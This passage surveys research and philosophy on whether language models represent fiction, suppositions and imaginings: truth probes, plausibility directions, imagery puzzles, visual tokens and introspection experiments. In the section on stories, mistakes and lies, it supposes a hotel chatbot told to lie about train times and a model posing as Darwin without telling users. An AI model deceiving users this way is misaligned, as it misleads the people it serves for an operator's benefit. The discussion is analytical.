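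Ordinary truth probes may be badly suited to studying fiction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on statements that are neither true nor false, and found that probes trained only to choose between "true" and "false" often confidently chose one. Probes with a third option did much better. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used such probes on 21 models in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Some of their statements came from well-known fiction, such as one that puts the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and others used made-up place names that the models were unlikely to have encountered.

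Dies and colleagues also put 100 of these statements in a prompt and asked whether real facts were true. The unfamiliar statements generally disrupted the models' judgements more than the fictional ones did, and often made them stop accepting more than half of the truths they had accepted before. One explanation is that models have learned to keep familiar fiction separate from facts. That wouldn't help much with Grizel, who isn't from familiar fiction.

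Other researchers have found markers of how plausible an event is. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared matched sentences, such as ones about chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday. By averaging the differences between a model's activations for pairs of such sentences, they found directions that separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions classified new sentences at least as well as the models' own probabilities for those sentences did, and sometimes much better. These directions are related to fiction but don't mark it, because a realistic novel may contain nothing impossible, and a physics lecture may describe impossible events to explain why they can't happen.

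In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of three models that respond to how story-like a text is. Disabling many of these parts made the models worse at predicting stories in particular. But a text can be both story-like and true, as a memoir is, and the parts also responded to differences among historical texts. So if the dragon story activates them, that shows that the model has recognised a narrative, but not that it treats the dragon as unreal.

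In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide the most direct evidence that a model can mark a statement as false while using it. They presented a false statement as fact in Qwen3-8B's prompt. They then used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly than when the prompt contained no such statement. When the model went along with the statement, it almost always mentioned that the information came from the prompt. It used the statement without mentioning this in only 9% of its answers to simple questions.

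Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents that treated thousands of other false statements as true, with each document's false statement included in its prompt. For new false statements, the 9% rose to 86%, and the words for falsehood almost disappeared from the readings. When asked, the model could still tell fairly well whether things such as Hogwarts were real or fictional. So it could treat a false statement in its prompt as true and still recognize fiction in general.

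### Marked as fiction, or true by another standard?

We can understand a model writing about the dragon in two ways. On the marking view, it has a single standard of truth, set by the real world, and marks the dragon as part of a story, so it represents that there is a dragon on the roof without aiming at truth. On the shifting view, its standard shifts with the text, so that for the time being a state is correct if it matches the story. The state then aims at truth, but about the world of the story, like the state about Strelsau in a model that has only had pre-training.

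The studies of historical characters support marking. Llama could concede the modern view of the aether while speaking as Darwin, so that view must have remained available to it. Qwen tended to mention where a false statement came from, which also looks like marking. Gemma's reversed readings support shifting, though only for the topic of the conversation. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model seemed to criticise its earlier claims about chakras, the readings moved part of the way back, so the real answers weren't lost.

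A shift is hard to tell apart from marking if it affects only one topic and is easy to undo. The test is whether the model can use the real answer and the pretended one at the same time. The farmer makes this harder to test, because a probe could respond to what is true, to what is true in the story or to what the current speaker accepts. Sturgeon and colleagues checked for one such confusion and found that the direction in Llama's activations that separates what a character would accept from what they would reject is almost perpendicular to the direction for truth. Their truth probe therefore wasn't simply detecting what Darwin would say.

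A state that leads the model to put a dragon on the roof is more like a novelist's decision, so its content is directive, and neither view quite fits it. Once the sentence is written, a state that tracks the dragon can describe the story.

The model also has to work out what would happen next. If the roof is thatch and the dragon weighs as much as a lorry, the roof should give way, because a real roof would. To get this right, the model has to combine an imaginary dragon with information about real roofs, which is much closer to supposing than to deciding. Interventions by Schouten and colleagues suggest that the directions in activation space that mark a statement as true help determine what a model infers from information in its prompt. Perhaps models reason from a supposition by temporarily treating it as true.

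Researchers could test this by changing the internal state that carries a model's information about how much weight thatch can bear. If its advice to a builder and its dragon story both changed to match, the same state would be contributing to both. Researchers could then check whether a state about the dragon affects the story as it should without changing the advice.

### A story, a mistake and a lie

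Suppose a hotel's chatbot writes "The last train leaves at midnight" when the last train leaves at half past eleven. The sentence could be part of a bedtime story a guest asked for. It could be an honest answer to a guest who wants to get home. Or the hotel might have told the chatbot to keep guests in the bar as long as possible.

Nothing has gone wrong in the bedtime story. If fine-tuning favoured the model's way of writing stories because people enjoyed them, that success didn't depend on real train times. The sentence in the honest answer, however, has failed to give the guest a true belief. If fine-tuning rewarded accurate answers, the internal state that produced it is probably defective too.

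In the lie, the model's internal state works as it should. It correctly represents that the last train leaves at half past eleven, and the model uses it to choose a sentence that will mislead the guest. The sentence has two conflicting functions. It is supposed to give the guest a true belief because it is a statement, and a false one because of the hotel's instructions. The lie depends on the first function, since guests would ignore what the chatbot said about trains if it were usually wrong.

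The hotel's instructions don't change the model's weights, so they can't give it a new function by selection. The function must instead derive from a general mechanism for following instructions, which fine-tuning presumably favoured, just as the function of the chameleon's pattern derives from the mechanism that produces it.

We could distinguish the three cases by giving the chatbot a correct timetable. An honest chatbot would correct its answer, a storyteller would not need to, and a lying one would keep saying midnight. If the timetable then changed so that the last train did leave at midnight, only the lying chatbot would have a reason to give a different time.

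A chatbot that knows nothing about the trains might also make up a plausible time. Some researchers have suggested that made-up answers like this are a kind of narrative. Liu and colleagues tested this idea by disabling the story-related parts of their models, but the effects on made-up answers were mixed. Under proper-function theories, such an answer is a mistake even if the mechanism that produces it also writes stories, because the guest asked for information and the chatbot was supposed to provide it.

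A sentence in a story can be wrong about that story. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) uses David Lewis's theory of truth in fiction to define plot holes. Roughly, what is true in a story is what would be true if someone told the story as fact and the world were otherwise as close as possible to how readers believe it to be. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Baker Street is closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. The text never states this, but we have no reason to think that Holmes's London is laid out differently from the real one. So if the bedtime story had already said that the railway closed years ago, the sentence about the last train would be an error, regardless of the real timetable.

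A character can lie without the model lying. If a villain in a story falsely tells a guard that the last train leaves at midnight, the villain deceives the guard, but the model doesn't deceive the user. This changes if the user doesn't know that there is a story. Suppose a company instructs a model to play Darwin and puts it on a website without telling visitors, and a student asks how light travels. The model might answer that an aether carries it, and its internal states might be the same as if the student knew it was playing Darwin. But storytelling is a convention between a writer and a reader, and the student isn't taking part in it, so to the student the answer is an ordinary statement, which fails because it is false.

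## A model asked to picture something or keep it in mind

When a language model writes a story about a dragon, its text represents the dragon. If someone instead asks the model to picture a dragon, or to keep one in mind, without describing it, whatever represents the dragon must be in the model's activations or in the reasoning it writes before it answers. To apply a functional theory to these cases, we need to know what produced the representation, what uses it, and whether training favoured that use.

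### Turning a D into an umbrella

If you picture a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the centre of its bottom edge, the result looks like an umbrella. Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah used puzzles like this in 1989 to study mental imagery. Psychologists have often assumed that people can solve them only by forming something like a picture and seeing what it looks like.

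McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave 60 of these puzzles to people and to language models. They wrote 48 themselves, so that these couldn't have been in the models' training data. Each of the 100 people listened to recordings of 15 puzzles and wasn't allowed to draw. Some figures look like several things (one could be balloons, flowers or an ice cream), so McCarty and Morales had 376 other people rate from 1 to 5 how well the answers fitted a drawing of the figure, and averaged these ratings with their own.

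People scored 2.85 on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.13, GPT-5 scored 3.35, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best with 3.65. The evidence is weakest for o3, whose p-value of 0.0067 misses the paper's threshold of 0.0028, which allows for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well as people, and most of the other models did worse. People answered 54 times that they didn't know, but no model did.

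GPT-5 scored much higher when it reasoned more before answering. Users can set the amount of reasoning, and its scores from the lowest setting to the highest were 2.04, 2.53, 2.97 and 3.35.

### Pictures or words?

McCarty and Morales conclude that the best models have a kind of mental imagery that may not be pictorial. A pictorial representation shares some structure with what it represents, as a drawing of a D shares the letter's shape, whereas a propositional representation, such as the sentence "the curve is on top", does not.

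The models received only text and apparently generated no images while solving the puzzles. They also did better with more reasoning, which consists of words. When McCarty and Morales had o3 generate an image at each step and work from it, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. Image generators are bad at combining parts as instructed, though, so o3 may have been working from faulty pictures.

A simpler explanation is that the models just reason in words. A model can write that the straight side of the D is now at the bottom and the curve is on top, that a hook hangs from the middle, and that people draw umbrellas this way. McCarty and Morales would count this as propositional imagery, so the disagreement is partly about what to call it.

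But their data also give us reason to doubt that the puzzles require imagery. Participants' ratings of how vivid their imagery was didn't predict their scores, and one participant who reported no imagery got the fifth-highest score of the hundred. If people can solve the puzzles without imagery, a model's success isn't good evidence that it has any. McCarty and Morales also mention a view on which imagining how things are arranged is separate from imagining how they look. If that view is right, the models might only be imagining how things are arranged.

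The format matters less to a functional theory. Once the model has turned the D, some state, whether a written sentence or a pattern of activations, represents a D lying on its straight side. The state isn't mistaken just because no such D exists. But if the model had turned the letter the wrong way, the curve would be at the bottom, and the model would probably not answer "umbrella". The state is therefore correct or incorrect depending on whether it fits the instructions, much as the robot's simulated position was correct if three steps would have led there.

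The effect of reasoning length suggests that later steps use earlier ones, but it doesn't show that they use this one. Extra reasoning could also help by letting the model consider more answers. A direct test would be to edit the model's reasoning so that it places the curve at the bottom, then see whether the model still answers "umbrella".

It is easier to explain why training would favour such steps. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers, which favours whatever steps lead to them. This explanation doesn't require any training on rotated letters, because a general ability to work through described changes would be enough for these puzzles.

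### Visual tokens

Some multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, can reason with more than words. While they work on a question about a picture, they generate extra tokens that their developers intend to carry visual information. These tokens seem like a good place to look for pictorial representations.

*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) compares the tokens a model generates for a picture, an altered copy of it, and a random other picture. The picture's tokens overlapped more with the altered copy's than with the random picture's, so the tokens depend on what is in the picture. But they could still be a by-product that the model doesn't use in its reasoning, so this result doesn't establish the paper's further conclusion that the model uses visual information when it reasons.

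To find out whether a model uses the tokens, researchers have to change them. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes experiments that replaced the tokens in four models with uninformative ones. In every case, at least one kind of replacement left accuracy roughly unchanged. One kind consisted of tokens for random parts of an image, which resemble the tokens the models normally generate. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) examines three models and finds that their tokens become less distinctive as a model generates more of them. Nearly identical tokens could hardly represent the successive steps of an argument.

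The model in *UniVLR* (2026) does better. Setting its tokens to zero lowered its accuracy on one test from 58.8% to 53.2%. Repeating the first token in place of the others lowered its accuracy on another test from 78.8% to 73.0%. Training probably never included zeros in those positions, so some of the first loss may come from the disruption rather than the missing information. Repeating a token is a fairer test because the model generated that token itself. The model kept most of its accuracy in both cases, so it can evidently answer most of the questions without the information in the tokens.

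If training rewards the tokens only for resembling the features of some picture, they will persist whether or not anything uses them. Their function would then be to resemble the picture, but they would have no consumer, so on Millikan's theory they would represent nothing.

*Mull-Tokens* (2025) describes a procedure that is more likely to give the tokens content. The model is first trained to produce them on examples of reasoning with text and images. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for their effect on the answer. Extra tokens helped the model more after this second stage, as one would expect if training had favoured their use.

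Even tokens that a model uses may not be imaginings. If the question is about a small detail in a picture, a useful token would represent that part of the picture, and it would be defective if it got the detail wrong. A puzzle about how a jigsaw piece would look if it were rotated would be a better place to look for content that isn't aimed at truth. Benchmarks that test whether models can find small details can't settle whether models produce such content.

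### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, prompted Anthropic's Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. A comparison prompt told them not to think about aquariums. Writing the sentence gave the models no reason to represent aquariums, whereas solving a puzzle gives a model a reason to represent the parts of the figure.

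Lindsey first obtained a vector for aquariums by recording a model's activations when it was about to respond to "Tell me about aquariums", then subtracting the average for 100 other words. If v is this vector and h is the model's activations at one token of the copied sentence, the measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline.

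In every model that Lindsey tested, the average similarity was above the baseline when the prompt told the model to think about the word. It was lower when the prompt told the model not to, but in most models still above the baseline. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. But sentences that merely mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference or none. The models were therefore responding to what the prompt told them to do, and not just to the presence of the word.

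*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a model that also accepts images. The model wrote a fixed sentence about the object in a picture, such as "This is a photo of a dog", while the prompt told it to imagine, or not to think about, a different object. In the later layers, activations were closer to the different object's vector under "imagine" for 95% to 99% of 150 objects. For unrelated objects, the figure was 35% to 59%.

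The result was nearly as strong, at 85% to 93%, when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used vectors derived from pictures of the objects instead of from words. This may not show that the model represents how the objects look, because they also found that the vectors from pictures and words become more alike in later layers. At that stage, the two vectors for pizza, for example, may both stand for the general concept and not for what a pizza looks like.

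Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, found a way to draw what a model is keeping in mind. They worked with models that generate both images and text. They took a model's activations at one word, put them in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", and had the model draw the result. When the prompt told a model called Show-o2 to think about a bicycle while copying a sentence, the model's activations at the word "the" produced a picture of a bicycle in all three attempts. This doesn't show that the activations themselves were pictorial, because the image generator made the pictures. The activations carried enough information to specify a bicycle, but the word "bicycle" does that too, and it isn't pictorial.

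### Does anything use the thought?

Some parts of a network carry information from earlier words to later ones, and Lindsey suggests that the thought may arise because they carry more from a word that an instruction marks as worth attending to. Lindsey suspects that this mechanism developed to let models talk about a topic when the prompt calls for it, and that models also use it to think silently about a word.

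It is harder to find anything that uses the thought. In Claude Opus 4.1, the similarity falls back to the baseline by the last layer, so the aquariums have practically no effect on the sentence. In the Claude 3 models, it stays above the baseline to the end, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to say the word. Even if the state looks like a by-product on this occasion, it could get its content, like the picture of a unicorn, from the general function of the mechanism that produces it. Here that function would be to help models talk about a topic.

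A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provides better evidence of use. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to identify a set of representations that a model is ready to put into words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to count to five and introspect, for example, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" appeared in the lens readings while it counted. When the researchers suppressed this set of representations, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. Anthropic reports that the arrangement emerged during training without anyone designing it.

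In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the representations of those principles largely reversed the improvement. So a representation can affect what a model does even if its content never appears in the text.

This doesn't show that a model uses the thought of aquariums while it copies a sentence. A better test would involve a thought that the model needs later. Suppose it picks a number without writing it down, copies a sentence, and then adds three to the number. If it picked five, researchers could change the representation to nine during the copying and see whether the final answer changes from eight to twelve. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not have settled on a number until it had to answer. (The model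 should pick the number itself, because it could simply look back at a number in the prompt.)

In an example from Braun and colleagues, the answer more plausibly depends on an unspoken thought. Several models correctly answer "Africa" when asked which continent the biggest land animal lives on. They never mention elephants, but the activations at the word "animal" produce a picture of one. This state aims at truth, though, because a model that represented a kangaroo there would have made a mistake and might answer "Australia".

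The thought of aquariums doesn't aim at truth, but this may be only because it can't be true or false. Like a rat's place cell on the unsaturated reading, it may stand for something without representing anything about it. To study imagining, researchers would need to have the model imagine something that could be true or false, such as that the aquarium in the hall is leaking. They could then check whether the model also represents a wet carpet, and whether it keeps the imagined leak out of its answers about the real hall.

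Some evidence suggests that models don't always distinguish thoughts from perceptions. In their main experiment, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma 3 a plain grey image and added the vector for an object to its activations. They then asked what it saw and whether it noticed an injected thought. In 35% of trials, Gemma named the object as a thought and not as something it saw. When they doubled the vector's strength, Gemma reported seeing the object 51% of the time. When they added a vector for pizza at the positions that carry the image, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

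Because the researchers put these states there, the experiment can't show what normally produces them, but it shows something about the parts of the network that use them. If Gemma reports seeing an object in a blank image, the report is defective because it is false, even though a weaker version of the same state might have led Gemma to report a thought.

### Does AI imagine?

In *Can AI imagine?*, Stuart describes several attitudes to the title question. Optimists take one sense of imagination after another, such as filling in what we can't see or exploring possible actions, and find a program that does something similar. Pessimists reply that real imagination requires agency and interaction with the world. Others don't care, but Stuart thinks they should because artists and scientists already build AI tools to extend their imaginations.

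Stuart suspects that pessimists expect imagination to involve spontaneity or responsibility because they value it as something that makes people special. Stuart thinks imagination is an "essentially contested concept", W. B. Gallie's term for concepts like art and democracy, where people agree on clear examples but keep disagreeing about what matters in them. If this is right, we will never agree on whether AI can imagine, but arguing about it may help us understand what we care about.

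Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic. He thinks that part of what we mean by "imagination" is the kind of process that produces creative work. On this view, an AI system that is creative also imagines, and he thinks that some systems already are creative or soon will be. He replies to several reasons for denying this:

- Consciousness: it isn't clear how we know that AI systems lack it, and artists often report that their best work comes from the subconscious.
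- Agency: Neil Young says that he stops writing a song as soon as he starts trying to think. When someone strums a well-tuned guitar, the harmony is no accident, although the guitar has no intentions. Training tunes a network in a similar way.
- Self-knowledge: Kind suggests that we credit people with imagination because they can describe how they came up with their work. But many artists can't. (GPT-4 readily explained how it had written a poem, but got the rhyme scheme wrong.)
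- Mental imagery: people may be able to imagine that something is so without any imagery, and some researchers doubt that human imagery is pictorial.

He also denies that the creativity belongs to the programmers, since nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows. He answers the complaint that AI only imitates its training data by saying that human artists learn from other people's work too.

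Langland-Hassan suggests that image generators may even have imagery in Nanay's sense, because they reuse weights they first learned by classifying images. His reasoning doesn't seem right for the adversarial networks he describes, where one network generates images and a separate one judges them. It fits Gemma better, since the same layers process both pictures and instructions to imagine.

These replies are fairly persuasive about creativity, but they don't help much with content. A network could produce a startling picture even if all its states with content aimed at truth. A Dreamer agent's rollouts contain good candidates for states that don't aim at truth, yet nobody would call the rollouts creative works. Kind describes a mathematician, Marisol, who finds a creative solution by following familiar rules along an unusual path, apparently without imagining anything. Langland-Hassan is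 inclined to say that she did imagine. If "imagine" is used that broadly, it no longer distinguishes states that aim at truth from states that don't.

### Does content require a picture or an experience?

*Visual mental imagery* (Kunda, 2018) adapts three criteria from research on people to decide whether an AI system uses imagery. The system's internal representations must be visual and image-like, they must not simply match what it is currently perceiving, and they must help it perform some task. The format of the input doesn't matter, so a program that receives the word "cat" and reasons with a picture of a cat uses imagery. If a program receives the picture but stores only the word, it doesn't use imagery.

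GPT-5 doesn't meet the format criterion if it represents the turned D as a sentence, and visual tokens that have no effect on the answer fail the criterion about use. Kunda also thinks we can find out exactly what an AI system represents by looking at its code, its inputs and its state while it runs. This may work for a program whose designer chose the format of its representations, but researchers who study trained networks have to rely on probes and interventions.

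Of the three criteria, only the one about use bears on whether a state has content at all. A beaver's splash, for example, represents danger without looking like it. Format can still affect what a state represents. A picture of a turned letter D has to show how wide the curve is, whereas a sentence can leave this open. But format doesn't determine whether a state aims at truth, since the same picture of a living room could be a record of how the room looks or a designer's suggestion for it.

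The theories of Millikan, Papineau and Shea don't require consciousness for content either. On Papineau's account, a signal in the visual system can represent an edge whether or not the person is aware of it. A teleosemanticist could therefore accept that GPT-5 represents a turned D without deciding whether GPT-5 has experiences. Anthropic's researchers similarly study which information a model can use for reasoning and report, and take no position on subjective experience. Some philosophers think that all genuine content depends on experience, but they would have the same objection to a functional account of belief.

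Imagination in the full human sense may require more. If picturing an umbrella means having an experience like seeing one, evidence about functions can't establish that a model does it. The participant who reported no imagery presumably didn't picture an umbrella in this sense, but could still work out what a turned D with a J below it would look like.
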